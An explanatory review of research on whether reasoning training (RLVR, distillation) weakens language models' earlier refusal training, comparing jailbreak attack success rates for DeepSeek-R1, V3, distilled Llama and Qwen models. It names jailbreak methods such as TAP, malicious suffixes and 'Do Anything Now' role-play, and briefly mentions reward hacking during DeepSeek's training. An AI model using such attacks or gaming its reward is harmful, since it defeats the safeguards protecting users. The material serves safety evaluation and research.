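# Does Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Erode a Language Model's Earlier Safety Training?

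## What do refusal training and reasoning training each do to a model?

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers who release one as an assistant usually train it to refuse requests they judge harmful, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. Safety training is any training stage meant to produce refusals or to keep harmful content out of answers. Since late 2024, many developers have also trained models to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate working that comes before the final answer, largely by rewarding correct solutions to math and code problems that a program can check. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training weakens safety training, partly because they use the same words for different training methods and different measurements.

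### Where refusal comes from

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. For Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the main pretraining mix contained 6 trillion tokens, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The result is a base model, which continues text and has not yet been trained to refuse. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39.0% of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model's answers to harmful requests on one benchmark were unsafe. The other 61% may include rambling continuations as well as refusals, because the paper counts an answer as unsafe only if it gives substantive help.

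Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model to give each token of those responses a higher probability. Some of these responses can be refusals. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published a complete recipe of this kind in *Tülu 3*, and about 111,000 of its 939,000 SFT prompts (12%) fall under safety and non-compliance. This category is broader than refusal. It also includes queries outside the model's scope, and declining a question because it has no answer, or because the model does not know the answer, is a separate behavior called abstention. SFT can have a large effect. In Olmo 3, Latif and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 39.0% for the base model, 8.9% after SFT on reasoning examples, and 3.0% for the ordinary chat version, whose SFT continued from the reasoning SFT checkpoint.

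Preference training follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Developers also include safety data at this stage. Up to 64,000 of Tülu 3's 425,000 preference prompts came from safety and non-compliance sets, and the Olmo 3 data table reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists a safety dataset in both the SFT and DPO stages.

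In open recipes, refusal mostly comes from SFT and preference training, before any reinforcement learning on math. The order is hard for outsiders to tell with commercial models, because leading models go through many rounds of training, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

### Rewarding correct answers

Lambert and colleagues named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and made it the last stage of Tülu 3's training. In RLVR, the current model writes several attempts at a problem. A program compares the final answer in each attempt with the known solution, or runs the submitted code against test cases. The training algorithm then makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable, and the cycle repeats with new problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its reasoning model,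 gives 16 attempts per question and 32 questions per step.

Formally, training looks for model settings $\theta$ that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ an attempt, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $v$ the checker's reward, which in Tülu 3 is 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model at the start of the stage, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Some researchers expect this term to protect refusals, but developers differ widely in how much they use it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) set $\beta$ to 0.04. DeepSeek-R1's developers used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every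 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without tying the model to its original behavior. Olmo 3's developers left the penalty out.

The algorithm in most of this literature is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeekMath introduced. Its predecessor PPO, the algorithm behind Tülu 3, needs an extra network to estimate how well an attempt should be expected to do. GRPO uses the average of the group instead. For $G$ attempts at one problem with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

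$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm applies each attempt's advantage to every token in it, including the chain of thought. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the advantages are zero and the problem provides no reward signal. *RePO* (2025) aims to fix this limitation.

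Nothing in this procedure concerns harm. The Tülu 3 prompts at this stage were math problems and instructions with checkable constraints, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. If the model refuses harmful requests less often afterwards, that is a side effect of changing weights that produce both its math answers and its refusals.

### Copying another model's reasoning

Distillation is a cheaper way to get a reasoning model. A stronger model writes out worked solutions, and a smaller one learns to reproduce them. This is SFT on long chains of thought, and it involves no reward and no attempts by the smaller model. DeepSeek released several distilled models alongside R1.

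RLVR selects among responses the model already writes, rewarding any that reach the right answer, whatever the route. Distillation trains the model to reproduce one particular text, token by token, even though many other responses would have been valid, as Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. Distillation can therefore pull a model toward text it would hardly ever have produced by itself.

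In the literature, "reasoning training" can mean SFT on reasoning traces, reinforcement learning, or both. The developers' report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes this kind of SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and notes that most recent open thinking models use only some of these stages. DeepSeek-R1 alternates SFT with reinforcement learning. Two reasoning models in Cho and colleagues' comparison, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker, were trained to reason with SFT alone, so findings about them concern the effects of copying reasoning traces, not of reinforcement learning.

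### Measuring refusal

To measure refusal, researchers send a model a fixed set of harmful requests and have a judge decide whether each response gives harmful help. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with a written rubric. The attack success rate is the share of requests that get a harmful answer. Some tests use the plain requests, and others use jailbreaks, which are versions rewritten to get around refusal.

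*HarmBench* (2024) is among the most common test sets. It launched with results for 33 models under 18 attack methods and includes its own classifier to judge responses. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes its requests as ranging from cybercrime and misinformation to chemical and biological harm. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) uses a stricter test. Its prompts request specific harmful information, and its evaluator scores how useful the response would be to someone who wanted it. It uses this standard because the paper found that jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so many reported successes yield nothing useful. SORRY-Bench includes a fine-tuned judge of whether a response fulfills the request, and AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades systems from Poor to Excellent.

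A model that refused everything would score perfectly on all of these. Careful researchers therefore also use an over-refusal set such as XSTest or OR-Bench, which consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A reasoning model's chain of thought can contain the harmful instructions even when the model refuses in its final answer, so Latif and colleagues report one rate for the final answer and another for the chain of thought and answer together.

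Scores from different judges can't be compared directly. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on the same responses from two Llama models under a jailbreak attack. On 520 responses from Llama-3, the HarmBench classifier gave an attack success rate of 1.9% and OpenAI's moderation tool gave 7.7%. On Llama-2 they gave 4.4% and 3.5%, so the two judges rank the models in opposite order. A human annotator saw little difference between the models (4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3). Some of the gap between the judges comes from definitions, since the moderation tool has no category for misinformation, and some comes from errors, such as flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. The cutoff also matters. For one judge that scores harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s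 gave 1.3%.

These were two old models and one annotator, but other comparisons point the same way. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) ran seven judges on one dataset and found agreement of about 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The StrongREJECT evaluator and a Claude-based judge barely agreed beyond chance, at 0.033, while the SORRY-Bench and AILuminate judges reached 0.668. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluation methods and found that they disagreed even when they all used the same underlying model. Judges that agree can still be wrong, because they can share blind spots, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out.

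Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, add that two rates may not even estimate the same quantity, as when one study samples a single response per request and another samples many and keeps the worst. They liken this to comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate. The most trustworthy measure here is therefore the change in one model's rate from before to after a single training stage, using the same prompts, sampling and judge. Even that can mislead if the stage changes how the model words its refusals and the judge looks for set phrases.

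### Why harmless training came under suspicion

The worry that further training can erode safety training is older than reasoning models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues further fine-tuned two models that had safety training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They tested each with 330 harmful requests in 11 categories taken from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate counted only the 5s.

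In the study's attack experiment, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. More relevant here, fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the rate. After a single pass over Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with helpful responses, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised the rates by 19.4 and 11.5 points, respectively. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to larger increases. Mixing 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate only to 22.1%, still four times its starting level.

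Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training as new examples overwrite it, or that training for helpfulness may conflict directly with training for harmlessness. They did not determine which explanation was correct. Either would be a concern for reasoning training, which also consists of harmless problems with helpful solutions and often comes after safety training. But all these experiments used SFT, so they apply directly to distillation, which is the same method with longer examples, and only by analogy to RLVR.

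### When a missing refusal counts as erosion

Refusal erosion is the refusal rate before a training stage minus the refusal rate after it. The term applies only to models that had refusal training before that stage, and many reasoning models did not.

| Model | Starting point | Reasoning training | Could that training erode refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Base model | RLVR only | No, there was none to lose |
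| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | Base model | Reinforcement learning only | No, there was none to lose |
| Olmo 3 Think | Base model | SFT, DPO, then RLVR | Yes, from the end of SFT onward |
| Cho and colleagues' 32B model | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR only | Yes |
| s1.1-32B, OpenThinker | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT only | Yes |

The "Instruct" in a model's name means that its developers have already trained it to be an assistant, normally with refusals among the training examples. RL-Zero models are trained without that step. In Latif and colleagues' test, one of them, an Olmo 3 model trained on general tasks, gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 39.0% for the base model. Developers should care about this increase, but it doesn't show that reasoning training eroded earlier safety training, because this model had none.

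The choice of baseline matters just as much when a model already has safety training to lose. Lambert and colleagues report the average score on six safety tests (higher is safer) after each training stage of their 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model: 93.1 after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR, the reasoning stage. The score fell 5.9 points during DPO and 1.7 during RLVR, so using the SFT model as the baseline would wrongly attribute the full 7.6-point loss to reasoning training.

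## How easily did DeepSeek-R1 and similar open models give in to harmful requests?

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, with downloadable weights. Eleven days later, Cisco published a test in which R1 blocked none of the jailbreak attempts, a 100% attack success rate. That result set off much of the argument about whether reasoning training damages safety.

### The Cisco test

The researchers worked at the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, a security firm that Cisco bought in 2024. They drew 50 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench and used a program to search for a way to get each one answered. A request counted as answered if any attempt succeeded. They set the models to give their most repeatable output, and people checked the automatic judgments of whether the attacks had succeeded. The tests cost less than $50 in total.

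The other models were Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. OpenAI's o1 had the lowest attack success rate, 26%, and the other four ranged from 36% to 96%. The o1 tested was the early o1-preview version, according to Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*.

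Cisco counts only R1 and o1-preview as reasoning models, so the model that scored 96% was an ordinary chat model. It was probably Llama 3.1 405B, because commenters on Cisco's post said its chart put Llama and GPT-4o close to R1, and one gave ChatGPT's figure as 86%. The 96% model gave in to 48 of the 50 requests, two fewer than R1, while o1-preview did best of the six models.

Cisco suggested that R1's training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms." Its test could not show this because it did not compare R1 with an earlier version. DeepSeek also used distillation to make the smaller R1 models, not R1 itself.

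### Other tests of R1 under attack

R1 also did badly in DeepSeek's own safety tests. The company later added a safety report to its technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, and there is one in the supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o judged each response as safe, unsafe or a bare rejection. When asked plainly, R1 gave unsafe responses to 25.2% of the questions. DeepSeek then randomly combined the questions with a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates, and R1's unsafe rate rose to 85.9%. The same jailbreaks raised o1's rate only from 9.0% to 12.1%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 10.7% to 26.2%. They also made o1 reject far more of the questions (79.8%, up from 50.4%), while R1 rejected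 fewer (1.9%, down from 5.6%).

These comparisons make the commercial models look somewhat safer than they would on their own, because DeepSeek could test them only together with whatever filters their developers run. DeepSeek's online service has a filter too. A keyword list flags suspicious conversations, and V3, the company's ordinary chat model, then reviews them against written safety standards. With this filter on, R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks was 4.3%. People who download the weights and run R1 themselves have no such filter unless they add one.

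In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested DeepSeek's R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1. The results appear in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, and CAISI considered it the most secure of the three. The American reference models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) answered 8%.

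TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives slightly different figures, 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models. It also reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights. That can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of the other three. Company filters may therefore explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it, since gpt-oss is also an open model. GPT-5 and gpt-oss are reasoning models too, so, like o1-preview, they show that a model can be trained to reason and still resist most jailbreaks.

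### R1 against V3

R1 is easy to jailbreak. To find out whether reasoning training made it so, several groups compared it with V3, which has the same size (671 billion parameters) and pretraining but doesn't produce a long chain of thought.

*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gap between R1 and V3 on plain requests. The team wrote 3,100 test cases based on a Chinese standard for generative AI services, in Chinese and English versions, and used GPT-4o and a Qwen model as judges. Averaged over the four scored categories and both languages, the attack success rate, meaning the share of requests that drew an unsafe response, was 42.3% for R1 and 11.1% for V3. The paper's results section gives the gap as 31.25 percentage points, while its introduction gives 30.4. The gap was much wider in English, where the rates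 were 62.2% for R1 and 12.9% for V3, than in Chinese, where they were 22.5% and 9.3%.

When Ying and colleagues added jailbreaks, the order reversed and V3 did worse than R1. V3's rates reached 95 to 100% in many categories, while R1's were typically 80 to 90% in Chinese and 85 to 95% in English. Ying and colleagues still conclude that a visible chain of thought raises risk even under jailbreaks. This doesn't fit their results for R1 and V3, although the reasoning model QwQ-32B did do worse than four other Chinese chat models.

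Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, also found that whether R1 is safer than V3 depends on the test. They compared R1, V3, OpenAI's o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, using GPT-4o to judge the responses. R1 was safer than V3 on AirBench, a set of 5,694 prompts drawn from government regulations and company policies (51.6% safe responses versus 38.8%). It was less safe on requests for help with cyberattacks (7.4% versus 14.6%) and on requests to run malicious code (49.6% versus 82.2%). R1 resisted jailbreaks better, with an attack success rate of 73.9% versus 84.6% for V3. The safest model overall was o3-mini, which is also a reasoning model, but jailbreaks still succeeded against it 56.6% of the time.

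In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, a paper from the LLMSEC workshop on language model security, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) compared three reasoning models, each paired with a non-reasoning model. They ran 35 attacks in seven categories using garak, an open-source tool for testing language models. The reasoning models were slightly more robust on average, with an attack success rate of 42.51%, compared with 45.53% for the others. DeepSeek-R1 was more robust than DeepSeek-V3 by a similar margin.

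| Test | V3 (%) | R1 (%) | Which did worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, plain questions | 17.6 | 25.2 | R1 |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, with jailbreaks | 36.4 | 85.9 | R1 |
| Ying and colleagues, plain, Chinese | 9.3 | 22.5 | R1 |
| Ying and colleagues, plain, English | 12.9 | 62.2 | R1 |
| Zhou and colleagues, AirBench | 61.2 | 48.4 | V3 |
| Zhou and colleagues, cyberattack help | 85.4 | 92.6 | R1 |
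| Zhou and colleagues, malicious code | 17.8 | 50.4 | R1 |
| Zhou and colleagues, with jailbreaks | 84.6 | 73.9 | V3 |
| Krishna and colleagues, 35 attacks | 39.1 | 34.9 | V3 |

Every figure in the table is a rate of unsafe responses or successful attacks, so lower is better. For the first three tests by Zhou and colleagues, the figure is 100 minus the safety rate they report.

### Why the comparisons disagree

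Under jailbreaks, R1 gave in to harmful requests at high rates in all three studies (73.9%, 85.9% and mostly 80 to 95%). V3's rate varied more, from 36.4% to nearly 100%, depending on whose jailbreaks the researchers used. R1 looks much worse than V3 against DeepSeek's jailbreak templates and somewhat better against those of the other two groups, mainly because V3's results vary so much.

The kind of attack matters even more in the results of Krishna and colleagues. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an automated method that builds a jailbreak over several steps, succeeded 81.5% of the time against R1 and 3.7% against V3. Adding a malicious string to the end of a prompt worked 47.4% of the time on R1 and never on V3. But R1 wrote malware less often than V3 (64.2% against 89.5%), and it never produced the web-page code that attackers use to steal data from a browser, which V3 did 37.2% of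 the time. The TAP result may help explain Cisco's 100%, because Cisco describes its algorithm as going beyond its earlier work on TAP. The sample was small, however, as the two TAP rates match 22 and 1 successes in 27 attempts.

The reasoning models' small average advantage also depends on how the attacks are weighted. Of the 35 attacks, 17 are variants of the "Do Anything Now" role-play jailbreak, on which R1 and V3 scored almost the same, while TAP counts as one attack. If each of the seven categories has equal weight, the reasoning models average 45.1% and the ordinary models 44.4%, so the advantage disappears. For the DeepSeek pair alone, equal weighting puts R1 at 46.7% and V3 at 38.2%. Neither weighting is obviously right, and a three-point difference that changes sign between them is weak evidence for either side.

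Results also differ depending on whether the judge reads the chain of thought. In DeepSeek's HarmBench tests without the filter, V3's safety score was 67.0%. R1's was 58.0% when the judge saw only the final answer and 35.0% when it also saw the reasoning. So 23 of the 32 points between R1 and V3 came from including R1's reasoning. Ying and colleagues blame R1's visible reasoning for its higher rates on plain requests, and if their judges read that reasoning, some of the gap they found also comes from the reasoning rather than the answers. Harmful text in the reasoning is still a risk, since anyone running R1 can read it, but it is a different failure from answering a request that V3 would refuse.

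DeepSeek adds that much of R1's poor HarmBench score comes from copyright failures, such as supplying song lyrics on request. Across six public safety benchmarks, again without the filter, R1 averaged 85.9% with its reasoning included and 89.7% without it, and V3 averaged 91.5%.

### Worse answers when refusal fails

Attack success rates don't measure how much help a harmful answer gives, so Zhou and colleagues also scored unsafe answers for helpfulness. They took the AirBench prompts that both models in a pair had answered unsafely and scored the answers with two reward models, the kind used in RLHF to predict people's preferences. R1's unsafe answers scored higher than V3's, and the distilled 70B model's scored higher than Llama 3.3's. The reasoning models' answers were usually more detailed and better organized.

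A second test had similar results. Each model played an attacker trying to trick a target model, over several messages, into revealing sensitive information or running malware. Another model graded the attacker's skill from 0 to 5. R1 averaged 2.89, compared with 2.17 for V3, and the distilled model averaged 1.96, compared with 1.61 for Llama 3.3. R1's largest lead over V3 was in persuasion (3.78 against 2.58).

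Reward models can give higher scores for neat formatting as well as for useful content, so the first test may overstate the difference. The finding is still plausible, because reasoning training is meant to make models better at hard tasks, and some harmful tasks are hard. This problem is separate from refusal erosion, since a model could refuse as often after reasoning training as before and still do more damage when it complied.

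### R1 never had V3's refusals

The comparisons between R1 and V3 share a deeper problem. They would measure the effect of reasoning training only if DeepSeek had made R1 by training V3 further. It didn't. R1 began from V3-Base, the pretrained model from which DeepSeek also made V3, and went through four stages:

1. **First SFT.** DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of long worked solutions. Most came from the RLVR-only model R1-Zero, and DeepSeek rewrote them to be easier to read.
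2. **First reinforcement learning.** This was RLVR, with an extra reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language.
3. **Second SFT.** DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct reasoning solutions, most of them written by the model from stage 2, and about 200,000 other examples, some reused from V3's own SFT data. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on them, starting over from the pretrained weights.
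4. **Second reinforcement learning.** This stage ran for 1,700 steps. General prompts, with rewards for helpfulness and safety, entered only in the last 400.

V3 and R1 therefore started from the same pretrained model, and R1 never had the weights produced by V3's safety training. Comparing them means comparing two complete procedures for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, which differ in the amount of safety training as well as reasoning training. The restart in stage 3 also complicates the comparison, because the first round of reinforcement learning affected the final R1 only through text that the resulting model produced and R1 then learned to copy.

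The safety training that DeepSeek describes for R1 came at the end. To build the safety reward, DeepSeek collected responses to 106,000 prompts, labeled each response safe or unsafe, and trained a model to tell the two apart. That model scored R1's entire response, including the chain of thought. The prompts for reinforcement learning included 12,000 questions about harm. DeepSeek kept this phase short because longer training on preference-based rewards led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without giving better answers. A simple explanation for R1's weakness is that it had too little safety training to begin with, as Zhou and colleagues also suggest.

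If the examples reused from V3 included refusals, R1 could still have learned to refuse in stage 3 and then partly lost that behavior during the first 1,300 steps of stage 4, before the safety reward was added. DeepSeek tested the intermediate versions on math, code and general tasks but reported safety scores only for the finished R1, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this happened. Later experiments measured safety before and after reasoning training in smaller models.

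The other two pairs in Krishna and colleagues' study are no closer to such a test. One pair is Qwen's reasoning model QwQ-32B and a Qwen model specialized for code. The other is a 49-billion-parameter reasoning model from NVIDIA and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama.

### The distilled Llama model did have refusals to lose

DeepSeek distilled six smaller models from R1. It lists pretrained checkpoints as the starting points for five, so comparing one of those with its family's chat model repeats the mistake of comparing R1 with V3. The sixth, the 70B model, started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already given safety training. DeepSeek fine-tuned it for two to three passes over the 800,000 examples from stage 3 and used no reinforcement learning. Comparing this model with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is therefore a valid before-and-after test of SFT on reasoning traces, but not of reinforcement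 learning.

| Test by Zhou and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B (%) | After distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, AirBench | 52.9 | 46.0 |
| Safe responses, cyberattack help | 27.1 | 22.3 |
| Safe responses, malicious code | 70.4 | 43.2 |
| Safe conversations, phishing | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Attack success, jailbreaks | 82.1 | 74.6 |
| Full answers to harmless requests | 96.8 | 94.8 |

The safety rate fell by 4 to 27 points across the four sets of harmful requests, as one would expect from the results of Qi and colleagues. Within AirBench, the distilled model did more than 20 points worse than Llama in categories such as security risks, but 11 points better on hate and toxicity.

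The last two rows show that distillation didn't just make the model more compliant. The distilled model resisted jailbreaks somewhat better than Llama did, and it fully answered slightly fewer harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues saw cases in which reasoning models identified a danger while working through a jailbreak and then gave a relatively safe answer. Llama 3.3 doesn't reason this way before it replies. Training it to copy R1's reasoning may therefore have weakened its existing refusals while giving it another chance to identify a harmful request.

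## Does refusal fall when the same model is tested before and after the reinforcement learning?

A fair test of reinforcement learning starts with a model that already refuses harmful requests and measures its safety in the same way before and after RLVR. Three studies come close to this, and their results conflict. Cho and colleagues found no loss of safety on average in Qwen2.5 models. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) found that a small model refused up to 18 points less often after GRPO on arithmetic. Latif and colleagues found that the share of unsafe answers from Olmo 3 mostly fell during its reinforcement learning stage.

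### Six Qwen models before and after RLVR

Cho and colleagues tested six pairs of models, each a Qwen2.5 model before and after RLVR. They trained three of the RLVR models themselves and took the other three from public releases. Five of the RLVR models were trained on math and one, CodeR1, on coding. For comparison, they also tested the SFT-only models s1.1-32B and OpenThinker.

Every model responded to 1,418 harmful prompts. A thousand of these came from BeaverTails, a broad collection of harmful requests, and the rest from four smaller sets on hate speech, polarizing topics, physical danger and general harmful questions. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses that the HarmBench classifier marked as harmful. A second trained model scored each response from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful).

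After RLVR, the harmfulness rate was 3.2 percentage points lower on average and the score was 0.019 lower. After SFT, the rate was 24.75 percentage points higher and the score was 0.828 higher. Cho and colleagues concluded that RLVR can improve reasoning without weakening safety. They support this with a theoretical argument that assumes correctness and safety are unrelated.

The RLVR average, however, mixes models that had safety training with models that did not. The paper reports each model's results on each prompt set. Averaging these results with equal weight on every prompt reproduces the published averages and shows what each pair contributed.

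| Starting model | Safety-trained? | Reasoning training | Harmful before (%) | Harmful after (%) | Change in rate (points) | Change in 0–4 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | RLVR, math | 26.0 | 28.6 | +2.6 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No | RLVR, math (GRPO) | 59.8 | 51.0 | −8.8 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No | RLVR, math (REINFORCE++) | 59.8 | 39.4 | −20.4 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | RLVR, code (CodeR1) | 14.5 | 15.2 | +0.6 | −0.21 |
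| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | RLVR, math | 14.5 | 16.9 | +2.3 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yes | RLVR, math | 9.8 | 13.8 | +4.0 | +0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yes | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8 | 25.0 | +15.2 | +0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yes | SFT (s1.1-32B) | 9.8 | 44.1 | +34.3 | +1.05 |

The changes come from unrounded figures, so some differ by 0.1 from what the columns would give.

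The average harmfulness rate fell only because it includes Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice. This pretrained math model gave harmful answers to 60% of the prompts before any RLVR, so it had no trained refusals to lose. Its improvement is also doubtful, because the 0–4 score for the same responses hardly changed. The harmfulness rate rose in all three pairs that started from a safety-trained model, by an average of 2.3 points.

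The paper's statistical test pooled all six pairs and gave a 95% confidence interval of −4.1 to −2.3 points for the change in rate. That interval reflects chance variation between prompts. It is little help in predicting what RLVR would do to another model, because the changes in these six ranged from −20.4 to +4.0 points.

The clearest rise in harmfulness was in the 32B model, whose rate on BeaverTails went from 9.9% to 15.7%, almost four standard errors. Its score there rose from 1.09 to 1.35. It barely changed on the other four sets, though, and giving each set equal weight shrinks the overall rise from 4.0 points to 0.7. Among the other two safety-trained pairs, the 7B model had a rise after math training small enough to be chance, and for CodeR1 the two judges disagree about the direction of the change.

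The safety-trained models also learned very little from RLVR. The 32B model's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 95.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 81.6% to 82.2% on the harder MATH500. It solved one more problem than before on AIME24, a set of 30 difficult competition problems. The 7B model lost a point on each of the first two tests and solved two more AIME problems. The main text gives GSM8K as the training set, but the appendix lists MATH. If it was GSM8K, the 32B model could already solve nearly all of the problems, so in most groups every attempt would have been correct, leaving GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from.

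The SFT models, by contrast, went from 13.3% on AIME24 to 60.0% (OpenThinker) and 53.3% (s1.1-32B). The large gap in harmfulness between RLVR and SFT therefore separates a model that hardly changed from two that changed a great deal. The comparison would be more convincing if the RLVR model had learned as much. The closest case in the study is Qwen2.5-7B, which gained 13.6 points on MATH500 through RLVR while its harmfulness rate rose by 2.6 points, but that model had no safety training.

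Cho and colleagues also kept training light by stopping it early. They set the weight of the KL penalty to 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model. These weights are small compared with DeepSeekMath's 0.04, so the penalty probably did little to keep the models close to their starting points.

The format of the safety test is another reason for caution. Instruct models learn to refuse in a particular chat format, but Cho and colleagues used a bare one and began every response with "Let's think step by step," as they had during their RLVR runs. They wanted a simple setting without instructions that might suppress harmful answers. But the rise in the 32B model's harmfulness scores may partly reflect training in that format, and might be larger or smaller in ordinary chat. The model's scores changed when they removed the opening words.

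### A small model that lost refusals while learning arithmetic

Lu and colleagues tested whether the last text used in pretraining affects how much refusal a model loses later. They started with a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model from the generation before Olmo 3, taken partway through pretraining, after about 49 billion tokens. From this copy they trained several branches that differed only in the next 500 million tokens. One branch trained on ordinary web text, and another on safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of those drafts.

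Every branch then went through the same SFT on 100,000 instructions, including examples of refusals. After SFT, the web branch refused an average of 89.5% of harmful requests across three test sets, and the safety branch refused 88.2%. The branches also scored about the same on general ability and on following instructions, so these tests would have given a developer no reason to prefer one to the other.

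The team next ran GRPO on these two branches. The task was to find the greatest common divisor of two integers between 1 and 1,000, with 4,000 problems for training and 400 held out for testing. A program checked the answers, and nothing in the reward concerned safety. The paper's appendix describes a repeat of the experiment with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. The team ran each experiment three times with different random seeds.

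| Task | Last pretraining text | Accuracy after GRPO (%) | Refusal lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor | Web | 59.4 | 16.9 ± 2.8 |
| Greatest common divisor | Safety | 58.7 | 6.1 ± 3.3 |
| Countdown | Web | 40.0 | 18.2 ± 1.6 |
| Countdown | Safety | 39.8 | 10.5 ± 2.4 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across the three runs. Accuracy on greatest common divisors started near zero, so the models learned a new skill.

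This is the most direct evidence that RLVR on harmless problems can erode refusal. The models had safety training, only GRPO took place between the two measurements, and refusal fell in both branches on both tasks. The two branches learned each task equally well, so the safety branch didn't keep more of its refusals by learning less. How much refusal eroded depended on something that none of the tests run before GRPO had detected.

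Refusal fell despite a KL penalty for diverging from the model's SFT version. The paper doesn't give the penalty's weight or the number of training steps, so we can't tell whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the drop.

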